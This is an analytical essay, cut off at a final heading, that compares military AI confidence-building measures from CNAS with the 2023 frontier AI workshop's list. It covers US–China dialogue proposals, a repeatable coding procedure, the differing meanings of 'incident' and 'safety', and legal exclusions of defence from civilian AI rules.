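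An army also knows how many tanks it has, but a developer may not know what its new model can do, because people discover some abilities only by testing the model after training. The developer's honest account may therefore be wrong, and a government that has passed it on to a rival may look deceitful. Red-teaming and evaluation can uncover facts that the owner does not yet know, which was not a purpose of Cold War inspections.

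Several of the measures began as industry practice or consumer protection. Developers were already publishing system cards, and C2PA grew out of concern about misleading content online. In 2023 companies made commitments to the White House on provenance, and several agreed to a public test of their models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some industry practice has since become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding US state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

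This origin makes the measures easy to adopt but weakens them as signals, because a signal is more credible when a hostile state would lose something by sending it. A developer that publishes a system card to satisfy its customers or a state law would publish it whatever its government intended towards China. A rival can therefore learn about the model from the card, but very little about the government's intentions.

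Another advantage, according to Shoker and colleagues, is that rivals could cooperate on safety research while keeping their performance research private, because the two are separate pursuits. They add that companies are often willing to release safety research for this reason. If they are right about the separation, much of the CNAS objection that shared testing strengthens a rival would no longer apply, but later work gives reasons to doubt that the two are always separate.

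### Problems the participants named

Participants were unsure what would persuade states to join. Countries with weaker technology may expect the measures to put them further behind. One idea was to offer access to shared testing facilities, and later data and subsidies for new companies, to states that accept monitoring. But the proceedings note that an offer of data may not be enough for the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, because they already have plenty.

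It was also unclear who would run the measures. Incident sharing, for example, needs money and a reliable third party with enough staff to receive reports and check their quality. Suggestions ranged from new offices in existing government agencies to new international institutions. Two groups independently brought up an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though the proceedings call the analogy potentially problematic. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points to a smaller part of that agency's work, its standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, which means governments don't have to argue over terms during a crisis. A common vocabulary for AI would need far less money and authority than an inspectorate.

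The most basic problem is that officials may not know what the models in their own country can do. A diplomat cannot credibly promise that no domestic company has a model able to help design a pathogen if nobody in the government has tested for it. Participants called for more frank meetings between technologists and policymakers, since earlier ones had been sporadic and relied on volunteers. Meetings alone would not entitle officials to any information, so a government that wants to make promises about its models probably needs an agency that tests them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that Washington and Beijing each need institutions that can evaluate models and have enough authority to sustain an agreement between them.

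### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Later researchers have tried to work out which measures rivals might accept. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries' documents already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, then rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Two of them rated each case independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate how often the raters had agreed.

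They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the systems they deal with. They also found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of interested parties, and moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations, red-teaming and watermarking.

A "moderate" rating can hide a large difference in what is being assessed. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does.

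The two countries' documents overlap only weakly on disclosing information about AI systems, which is a problem for the 2023 list because it depends heavily on disclosure. They overlap more on provenance, since documents from both countries call for labels that make AI-generated content traceable.

Siddiqui and colleagues divide their recommendations among four kinds of participant. Governments should discuss how to test for abilities that affect national security, and how to keep advanced models away from non-state actors such as criminal hackers. Standards bodies should work on reliability and red-teaming, but only for the safety of commercial products. C2PA should consider including Chinese companies. Track II meetings should take up newer ideas, such as a register of models trained with computing power above a set amount. Their list adds the register and the effort against proliferation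 to the 2023 list, and drops hotlines, incident sharing and table-top exercises.

The American evidence is dated because it came largely from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The paper also cautions that talks would not necessarily do the most good where the two sides already agree. Two governments might easily agree on labels for customer-service chatbots without making war any less likely. But the recommendation on non-state actors remains relevant despite the change of president. After Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from such actors, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026).

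### Which research rivals could share

Two countries may agree that a subject is important and still find it dangerous to work on together. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, therefore looked for topics that experts could discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or accidentally disclosing capabilities. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, applied similar tests to joint research. They took four areas in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters, and used their own judgement to rate how far each carried four risks.

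| Area | Advances AI abilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

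Verification here means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written rules and good practices, such as a common definition of an "AI incident". Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. Evaluations are methods for testing models. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on, though they do not advise against the other two.

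The ratings for evaluations suggest that safety and performance are not entirely separate. To measure the most a model can do, testers use techniques that improve its output. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Sharing a testing method can therefore help a rival get more out of its own models.

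In other cases the separation holds. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Negotiators would have to judge each test or tool by what else sharing it would reveal.

Verification could fill a gap in the 2023 list. The proceedings acknowledge that outsiders struggle to confirm what a developer writes in a system card, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. They propose joint red-teaming as a remedy. Verification would let a rival check some claims without giving it as much freedom to explore the model as red-teaming does. But methods for checking computing power are at an early stage, and a country that helps build a checking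 tool might hide a flaw in it and fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols get their low ratings because they mostly put into writing what everyone already knows, which also means a rival may learn little from them. The study did not compare the benefits of the four areas, so it can help a government avoid a dangerous project but not choose a valuable one. Its recommendations are for researchers as well as governments. They keep watermarks and incident reporting as topics for technical work but leave out hotlines and table-top exercises, which are not technical research.

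### A standing dialogue, and the return of cyber risks

By 2026 the United States and China were preparing official talks on AI, and *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposed a shorter list for them. The two governments would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. The proposal addresses states, but includes industry representatives in the subgroups. Its main functions do not include provenance, shared datasets or table-top exercises, but it adds the permanent body that the 2023 participants could not agree on.

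This body is modeled on the 1998 agreement on maritime safety talks. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in it. But those talks broke off for a long time after 2021, so the precedent is better evidence that a dialogue can recover than that it will be available in a crisis.

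Cyber risks, which the 2023 workshop had left to other forums, are now near the top of the agenda. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists offensive cyber threats first among the dangers for the two sides to discuss. CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents that involve AI. Asia Society would begin with cyber and biological misuse because both governments already recognise those risks. The older forums dealt mainly with what states may do to one another, but a model that finds software flaws could also help criminals, and neither government wants them to have it.

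Newer proposals also cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, though it was not one of the workshop's three target harms. Elmgren and Koh would include it in their proposed channel for incidents, and they note that Xi has recently expressed concern about it. Scientists from China and the West had raised the subject earlier in a series of Track II meetings. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes their 2023 call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This would cost companies far more than publishing a system card, so it would be a stronger signal, provided outsiders could check how a company decides which research counts as safety.

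## Comparing the lists measure by measure

Six of the workshop's seven measures have a rough counterpart among the thirteen from CNAS. Only the crisis hotline would have the same kinds of parties exchanging the same kind of information in both lists. These counts depend on judgements about what each document means, so another analyst needs to know how to redo them.

### A procedure another analyst could repeat

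NIST, the US standards agency, compares documents on cybersecurity and privacy item by item. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) explains the method. The analyst first writes down the purpose and assumptions, next chooses which kinds of relationship to look for, and then judges the pairs. Many comparisons skip the first two steps and report only that two items are "related", so readers cannot tell whether the items are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap.

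The purpose here is to find measures that a single negotiated text might cover. The steps are:

1. Take the thirteen measures in the CNAS paper and the seven that Shoker and colleagues list in their introduction, without splitting or merging any.
2. For each measure, record the harm it addresses, what it discloses or promises, who acts, who receives, when it operates, and whether an outsider can see compliance.
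3. Compare every CNAS measure with every workshop measure, which makes 91 pairs.
4. Record a loose match if both measures involve the same kind of act, such as opening a channel or publishing a document. Record a strict match if the actors and the information are also of the same kind.
5. Count how many measures on each list have at least one partner. Count measures and not pairs, because one measure can have several partners.
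6. Change each doubtful decision in turn and count again.

Three conventions settle most of the awkward cases. An optional part of a measure counts as part of it. "Actors" means states, companies or independent experts, so a navy and a foreign ministry both count as the state. Where a document offers several versions of a measure, the analyst codes the main one. For example, CNAS suggests that without an incidents agreement, a state could unilaterally declare that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. The tables below code the agreement, not the declaration.

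A second analyst should code the measures without seeing the first set of codes. Nobody has done that for the codes below, so the doubtful pairs deserve more attention than the exact totals.

### How the measures compare on paper

In both tables, "before", "during" and "after" refer to the accident, crisis or misuse that the measure guards against.

| CNAS measure | Harm | Disclosure or promise | Who acts → who receives | When | Can an outsider see compliance? |
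|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Careless military use | Principles | State → other states, own officials | Before | Statement yes, conduct partly |
| Track II dialogues | Misunderstanding | Experts' views | Experts ↔ experts | Before | No promise to check |
| Military talks | Misread deployments | How a system will behave | Military ↔ military | Before, during | Only the other side |
| Code of conduct | Careless military use | Rules for adopting AI | State ↔ state | Before | Depends on the rules |
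| Public stress on testing | Accidents from rushed testing | Support for strict testing | State → public, other states | Before | Statement yes, testing no |
| Published test procedures | Accidents from rushed testing | How testing works | State → public, other states | Before | Publication yes, practice no |
| Testing standards | Accidents from rushed testing | Common test practices | State ↔ state | Before | No |
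| Shared safety research | Accidents from unreliable AI | Research findings | Civilian scientists ↔ civilian scientists | Before | Mostly |
| Incidents agreement | Accidental escalation | Rules of behaviour, news of deployments | Military ↔ military | Before, during, after | Mostly |
| Marking | Misjudged autonomy | Degree of autonomy | Military → nearby forces | During | Mark yes, its truth no |
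| Off-limits areas | Unplanned encounters | Staying out | State ↔ state | Before | Partly |
| Human control of launch | Accidental nuclear war | A human decides | Nuclear state ↔ nuclear state | Before, during | No |
| No uncrewed launch platforms | Accidental nuclear war | Not deploying them | Nuclear state ↔ nuclear state | Before | Partly |

| Workshop measure | Harm | Disclosure or promise | Who acts → who receives | When | Can an outsider see compliance? |
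|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Escalation by misperception | Who or what caused an act | State ↔ state | Before, during | Only the other side |
| Incident sharing | Repeated failures and misuse | What went wrong with a model | Developers or states → shared database | After | No |
| System cards | Misjudged models | Uses, limits, test results | Developer → public | Before | Card yes, its accuracy rarely |
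| Provenance and watermarks | Doubt about what is genuine | Origin of content | Developer or state → anyone | During | Mark yes, a missing mark proves little |
| Red-teaming | Unknown dangerous abilities | What the testers find | Developers ↔ outside testers | Before | Only participants |
| Table-top exercises | Misunderstanding in a crisis | How each side would respond | States or experts ↔ each other | Before | Only participants |
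| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Help with building weapons | Tests, requests to refuse | Developer ↔ developer | Before | Only recipients |

Few measures on either list would let an outsider confirm compliance. The incidents agreement is the easiest to verify of the measures that bind armed forces because, as CNAS points out, other states can watch how a drone behaves even if they cannot read its code. CNAS describes common testing standards as neither enforceable nor verifiable. It also argues that a state that wants human control of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons may not need to verify what others do before committing.

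System cards have a less obvious weakness. According to Shoker and colleagues, a card often describes the base model, before the developer has trained it to behave more safely. The public usually gets only the later version, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests reported on the card.

### The seven pairs

Seven of the 91 pairs meet the loose rule:

- The incidents agreement and hotlines. This pair also meets the strict rule. CNAS suggests that the agreement might include a hotline between militaries for settling questions in real time. The workshop's hotlines would help states establish who or what was responsible for a military escalation. In both cases, one state asks another whether a human intended what a machine did.
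- The incidents agreement and incident sharing. Both involve telling others that something has gone wrong. But the first has militaries consulting over their own encounters, while the second has developers, or perhaps governments, adding model failures to a common database.
- Published test procedures and system cards. CNAS compares its measure to American policy on legal reviews of weapons, under which the United States encourages other states to hold strict reviews but does not share its reviews of particular weapons. A system card does what that policy avoids, because it gives the results for a particular model.
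- Testing standards and evaluation sharing. Governments would agree on how militaries should test their systems, whereas developers would hand each other actual tests.
- Shared safety research and evaluation sharing. This is the nearest miss, since civilians do the work in both. CNAS has in mind scientific cooperation like the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The workshop wanted companies to exchange lists of requests that their models should refuse.
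- Marking and provenance. Each attaches a sign to something so that a stranger can tell what part a machine played. One sign goes on a vehicle and the other on a picture or a text.
- Track II dialogues and table-top exercises. Shoker and colleagues themselves suggest Track II meetings as a setting for exercises between competitors. But an exercise requires participants to reveal what they would do in a particular crisis, and a dialogue does not.

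Under the loose rule, 6 of the 13 CNAS measures and 6 of the 7 workshop measures have a partner. Under the strict rule, 1 measure on each list does.

The seven CNAS measures with no counterpart on the frontier AI list are norms, military talks, the code of conduct, public statements about testing, off-limits areas and the two nuclear measures. Red-teaming is the only frontier AI measure with no counterpart on the CNAS list, because no CNAS measure lets a rival probe a weapon for faults. CNAS borrowed a scheme that includes inspections and observers, but none of its thirteen measures is an inspection.

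### How far the totals move

The next table changes one decision at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | CNAS, loose | Workshop, loose | CNAS, strict | Workshop, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 13 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 7 |
| Ignore the optional hotline in the incidents agreement | 6 of 13 | 5 of 7 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 7 |
| Match military talks with hotlines | 7 of 13 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 13 | 1 of 7 |
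| Reject marking and provenance | 5 of 13 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 7 |
| Reject Track II dialogues and table-top exercises | 5 of 13 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 7 |
| Assume that governments report incidents, and about military systems | 6 of 13 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Merge red-teaming with table-top exercises | 6 of 13 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 13 | 1 of 6 |
| Add the workshop's proposal on test procedures | 6 of 13 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 13 | 2 of 8 |

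The second-last row combines red-teaming with table-top exercises. This is plausible because the abstract of the proceedings treats them as one item, although the introduction lists them separately. When they are combined, every workshop measure has a counterpart on the other list, but red-teaming, the most distinctive workshop measure, seems to have one only because it is grouped with the exercises.

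The last row covers a proposal from the body of the proceedings that is not in their list of seven. States would share their procedures for ensuring that AI systems are safe, and might develop basic tests with their adversaries. They could also publish minimum standards of performance. A state that wanted to reveal less could name the people who must approve worrying capabilities. Shoker and colleagues cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons as a partial example. The proposal is very close to CNAS's proposals on test procedures and testing standards, so including it adds two more strict pairs.

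Rejecting all three doubtful loose pairs (hotline, marking and exercises) would leave 4 of 13 and 3 of 7, and the workshop's list would no longer look like a near-subset of the CNAS list. The strict result is less sensitive to such choices. Making all three changes that add strict matches raises the totals only to 4 of 13 and 3 of 8.

In every strict pair, including those that appear only after a change, both measures call for action by states. Where the workshop assigned a measure to companies, it resembles the CNAS measure only in the kind of act. A drafter looking for common ground should therefore start with the passages of the proceedings that address governments, which are easy to miss because most of the document is about developers.

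### Four words with two meanings

Some of the loose matches look closer than they are because the two documents use the same words for different things.

"Incident" is the hardest term to match across the two lists. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and CNAS cites the case among the incidents that drones have caused in contested areas. It was a confrontation between two states, whether or not the drone was working properly. The workshop's incidents are failures or misuses of a model. One example in the proceedings, which involved no encounter between armed forces, is a deepfake of an explosion at the Pentagon that reportedly made share prices dip. The workshop participants could not agree on which kinds of behaviour should count as incidents.

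The channel that Washington and Beijing are now setting up has the same ambiguity. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag incidents "that threaten national security", which could include a seized drone. But Bessent's examples, reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), were uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats. An official who read only those examples would probably not report a drone encounter through this channel.

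Evaluations of military AI and frontier AI can differ in what the tester hopes to learn. A navy that tests whether an uncrewed boat avoids other vessels wants to know whether the boat does its defined job. The Pentagon's principle of reliability, as quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), calls for testing of this kind, within "explicit, well-defined uses". A developer that tests whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent is checking for a dangerous ability that nobody designed it to have, so a high score is a bad result. Two governments could therefore promise to "share evaluations" while one expected proof that a system works and the other expected a list of its dangers.

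The two sources' meanings of "safety" can even conflict. For CNAS, a safe system works reliably and does not cause accidents. As an example of safety, the workshop proceedings describe a model that refuses to provide details about building a bomb. A bomb-disposal assistant that refused every question about explosives would be safe in the workshop's sense but useless, and perhaps dangerous, to the soldier relying on it.

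"Hotline" is the mildest case, since both documents mean a link between states, though not necessarily the same link. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the two governments announced a communication mechanism for AI incidents. China's Foreign Ministry said they would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had discussed the AI channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng. If "same actors" meant the same offices rather than the same states, the hotline, which is the only strict match between the lists, would no longer qualify.

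Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS run a Track II dialogue that has begun to publish parallel glossaries, so that American and Chinese experts can see what the other side means by its terms. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides exchanged twenty terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

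The American glossary usefully separates some military and frontier ideas, with one entry for "loss of control" and another for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The second includes cases where governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate a conflict, which can happen even when every machine is working as instructed. But the glossary has no entry for "incident", "evaluation", "safety" or "hotline". Negotiators who want a joint text would do well to define those four first, starting with "incident", because a channel for reporting incidents is already on its way.

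### What a count cannot show

The totals count every measure equally, so a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches counts as much as a company's habit of publishing a document with each new model. Removing both nuclear measures would raise the loose figure for CNAS from 6 of 13 to 6 of 11 and make the lists look more alike, but those measures are meant to prevent the worst outcome. Weighting the measures would help only if people agreed on the weights, and an analyst who chose them could produce almost any result.

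The totals also depend on how finely an author divides the subject. CNAS lists three measures on military testing, where another author might have written one.

The result depends even more on which documents are compared. If the Political Declaration's ten measures replaced the CNAS list, the hotline would no longer have a counterpart, because those measures concern a state's own forces. If the frontier list came from the 2026 proposal for a US–China incident dialogue, the incidents agreement would have a much closer match, because governments would notify each other directly.

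The two groups also did not work independently. Shoker and colleagues cite the CNAS incidents agreement when they discuss incident sharing, and a CNAS researcher took part in the workshop. Some of the overlap is therefore borrowing, which makes it weaker evidence that people with different concerns arrived at the same measures.

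## Why the lists developed separately

The people behind the frontier list knew the military one and borrowed from it, so ignorance did not keep the two apart. Five other explanations are worth testing, because each leads to a prediction that the record can bear out or contradict:

- Timing. CNAS wrote in January 2021, when military AI meant narrow systems that each did one job. If timing was the cause, lists written after capable general-purpose models appeared should have merged.
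- Harm. The military list is about accidental war, while the frontier lists are also about misuse, the spread of weapons and, later, loss of control. The lists should then differ where the harms differ and agree where they coincide.
- Information. Armed forces know about their weapons and companies know about their models. Measures should then vary with who holds the facts, even when the harm is the same.
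- Mandates. Weapons talks cover weapons, and civilian bodies have to leave defence alone. The division should then follow the rules of institutions, and groups without such rules should mix the two subjects freely.
- Secrecy. Governments will join a civilian process more readily if it cannot touch their armed forces. They should then insist on the exclusion, and civilian talks should be easier to start than military ones.

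### Timing

The AI successes that CNAS cites are in StarCraft, Dota 2, poker, go and simulated dogfights. Its main technical worry was brittleness, where a system beats humans in the laboratory but fails badly when conditions change. Human troops can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but CNAS judged that even the most advanced AI of the day could not understand guidance that broad. Today's language models can at least explain what the order requires and where it is ambiguous.

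Markings, off-limits areas and rules for encounters suit a machine that rigidly follows its programming. Someone drafting a list for such machines had little reason to ask a developer what else the software could do.

CNAS called AI a general-purpose technology, like computers or the internal combustion engine, meaning that militaries could put many different systems to many uses. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) uses the same phrase to mean that developers can adapt a single model to summarise intelligence, select targets or label satellite images. The shared phrase makes it easy to miss this change from many systems to one adaptable model, which made a second list necessary.

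Timing is therefore a good explanation for what CNAS included in its list and what it left out, but a much worse one for later documents. The final Political Declaration came a year after the release of ChatGPT, and none of its ten measures deals with general-purpose models or the companies that build them. Governments may simply have been slow. The 2023 workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues say that most governments had not fully grappled with military AI, "much less foundation models", and name Britain as the notable exception.

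The UN drew a sharper line between military and civilian AI after everyone involved had heard of general-purpose models, so slowness can't explain that separation. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). Eight months later it set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on civilian AI through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Each text excludes the other's subject.

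### Harm

The workshop proceedings open with five dangers from foundation models: accidents, inadvertent escalation, unintentional conflict, the spread of weapons, and interference with diplomacy. For the first three, Shoker and colleagues rely on Horowitz and Kahn's 2021 article on confidence-building measures. An accident here means a malfunction. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use AI inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict arises when uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it harder for a state to send its adversary clear signals. CNAS was concerned about the same three dangers.

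The military side also considered the spread of weapons. In March 2021 CNAS held a panel discussion, published as *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Helen Toner, then director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, named proliferation as one of two broad risks from military competition in AI. She said large powers might develop technology, such as autonomous drones, that helped small actors most. The 2024 resolution on military AI also lists proliferation to non-state actors, alongside miscalculation and escalation.

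Even loss of control has a military counterpart. CNAS describes a future in which combat becomes too fast for people to follow, so commanders hand decisions to machines to keep up. Chinese scholars have called this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". In both the military and frontier cases, humans can no longer end what they started. The commanders give up control under pressure, whereas the newer frontier proposals also cover the risk of a model that people cannot stop.

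Differences in harm explain some individual measures. For example, companies share lists of requests that a model should refuse, because a member of the public might ask a chatbot how to make a weapon, a risk that doesn't arise with a patrol drone. But the harms overlap too much to explain why there are two lists of measures.

### Who holds the information

Shoker and colleagues argued in 2024 that even confidence-building measures for military AI would need developers, academics and civil society to take part, because private companies build most frontier models.

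This explanation's prediction holds up well. Published test procedures and system cards both address the worry that a rival will misjudge a system, but they differ because governments hold the relevant information about military AI, while developers hold it about frontier AI.

The hotline is the opposite case. It is the only strict match between the lists, and on both lists a government has to find the answer and reply. One pair is not much evidence, but this match is what we would expect if the explanation is right.

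The lists are separate because governments can't always get the same access to the facts about frontier AI as they have for military systems, though this can change. Private firms also build warships and bombers, but governments negotiate about those without inviting the manufacturers. A navy that orders a ship can inspect it, test it and set its specifications, while an official may have no comparable right to see a model that a company built for the public.

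By 2024, governments had begun to gain some of that access through new institutes for testing models, though the institutes' resources were very unequal. Britain gave its institute £100 million, according to Shoker and colleagues, while a proposal before a US Senate committee suggested $10 million. As such institutes improve, officials will be able to answer more of a rival's questions about civilian models, which will weaken this reason for keeping the lists apart.

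### Mandates that leave defence out

The clearest evidence is in legal texts. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI products by risk, still excludes defence after its 2026 amendments, as Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* shows. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, has two exclusions. The table gives the wording of these exclusions beside that of the two UN resolutions.

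| Text | Wording | Place |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Does not apply to AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Article 2, paragraph 3 |
| Council of Europe convention, on defence | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" | Article 3, paragraph 4 |
| Council of Europe convention, on national security | A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests | Article 3, paragraph 2 |
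| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Their activities "are limited to the non-military domain" | Preamble |
| UN resolution on military AI | "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain" | Preamble |

These exclusions differ in how they work. A state that has joined the Council of Europe convention may choose to apply it to national security, but the convention excludes defence altogether. The UN limits appear only in the preambles. The resolution includes the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among the civilian dialogue's topics, so governments can discuss frontier models there as long as they avoid military uses.

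The EU exclusion depends on purpose. It applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a company doing defence work is outside the Act just as an army is. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for such purposes, which could mislead a reader, because the Act itself turns on how people market and use a system. The Act's explanatory *Recital 24* spells out the consequences:

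- If a provider sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the system is covered.
- If an army takes a system sold for civilian purposes and uses it for defence, that use is not covered.
- If someone puts a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act.

Some of these exclusions are older than the frontier lists. The Council of Europe's drafters copied theirs from the organisation's founding Statute, according to its *Explanatory Report* (2024). The Statute dates from 1949, so the exclusion can hardly reflect a judgement about AI. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act already excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The final Act extended the exclusion to defence and national security. The recital justifies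 this partly by the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI.

The UN has divided AI among three processes, for weapons, for other military uses and for civilian uses. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Shoker and colleagues point out that these talks leave out generative AI, which is not obviously a weapon but can still influence a conflict. The 2024 resolution on military AI then asked states for their views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

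Mandates are a good explanation for why governments have kept the subjects apart, and they fit the official record very closely. But they cannot explain why the two main lists differ, because none of these rules bound the expert groups that wrote the lists, CNAS and the Berkeley workshop. Both groups were free to mix the subjects, and to a limited extent they did.

### Secrecy

Successive drafts of the UN panel's mandate show that military AI was excluded deliberately. The opening paragraph of the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In the third revision, the resolution itself focused on non-military AI and did "not touch" military development or use. The fourth revision, of July 2025, extended the limit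 to everything the panel and the dialogue would do, and the final text kept that wording. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN's record.

The secrecy explanation predicts this. By contrast, five states, including the United States, voted against the Assembly's resolution on military AI later in 2025. But the comparison is loose because the texts differ in much more than secrecy, and nobody knows how states would have voted on a civilian panel with some military work.

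The drafts' wording could also have come from diplomats who had no secret to protect but wanted to stop a new body from taking over the work of their existing weapons forum. The closest thing to an official statement about secrecy is in the EU recital, which cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security activities.

Secrecy also matters outside defence. Workshop participants asked how developers could report incidents accurately while protecting their intellectual property and their users' privacy. They noted that other industries handle such problems with anonymised data, trusted third parties and confidentiality agreements. The military list also includes many disclosure measures, such as notice of deployments and published test procedures. Secrecy probably made governments more willing to leave defence out of civilian talks, but it is unclear from the documents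 how much it mattered compared with their existing mandates.

### People and papers in common

Depp and another CNAS researcher, Bill Drexel, both took part in the workshop and co-wrote the proceedings. The proceedings cite the CNAS list, Wehsener and colleagues on nuclear command, Puscas's UN study and several articles by Horowitz. Shoker and colleagues write that governments can "fold" the workshop's measures into existing commitments on AI, such as the Political Declaration.

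The proceedings also apply one of the company measures to armed forces. A system card for a model used in defence should describe the danger that operators will rely on it too much, so that outsiders can interpret its behaviour after an accident. The example is a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon used in combat. Experts disputed this description. A card might have helped them judge what the drone could do, though not what its operators had told it to do.

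In March 2024, the day before the Declaration's endorsers first met, Shoker and three colleagues from OpenAI and the Berkeley lab went further and proposed that the endorsers exchange red-teaming and evaluation results, drawing on the expertise of the new testing institutes. But they also wrote that nobody should expect those institutes to set the norms for how militaries behave towards each other. At the time, even the British institute limited its work on misuse to non-state actors. So the people most interested in connecting the lists still wanted different institutions in charge of each.

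CNAS included shared civilian research on AI safety among its thirteen measures. It also suggested further study of AI's links to biosecurity and cybersecurity, both of which became central to frontier AI lists.

Some documents from before the workshop also discussed the subjects together. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania's CSET paper, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, connected technical safety to relations between rival states. It appeared in December 2019, the year before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large general-purpose model, so it is a precedent for discussing safety and military stability together, but not for a list of measures on frontier models.

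Congress appointed the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission's final report of March 2021 covered AI policy very broadly. Speakers at the CNAS panel that week described separate chapters on preparing the Defense Department for AI, the risks of AI-enabled weapons and the difficulties of testing. The confidence-building measures were in the weapons chapter. The first was a public US commitment that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which the United States would then ask Russia and China to match.

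Horowitz and Scharre had both advised the Commission, and Horowitz was pleased that it had taken up some of their ideas. The workshop proceedings later cited the same chapter as an example of a call for confidence-building measures. The Commission covered both subjects in one volume but did not produce a joint list. Toner noticed that readers came away with very different impressions depending on which chapters they had read.

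### Whether the separation was useful

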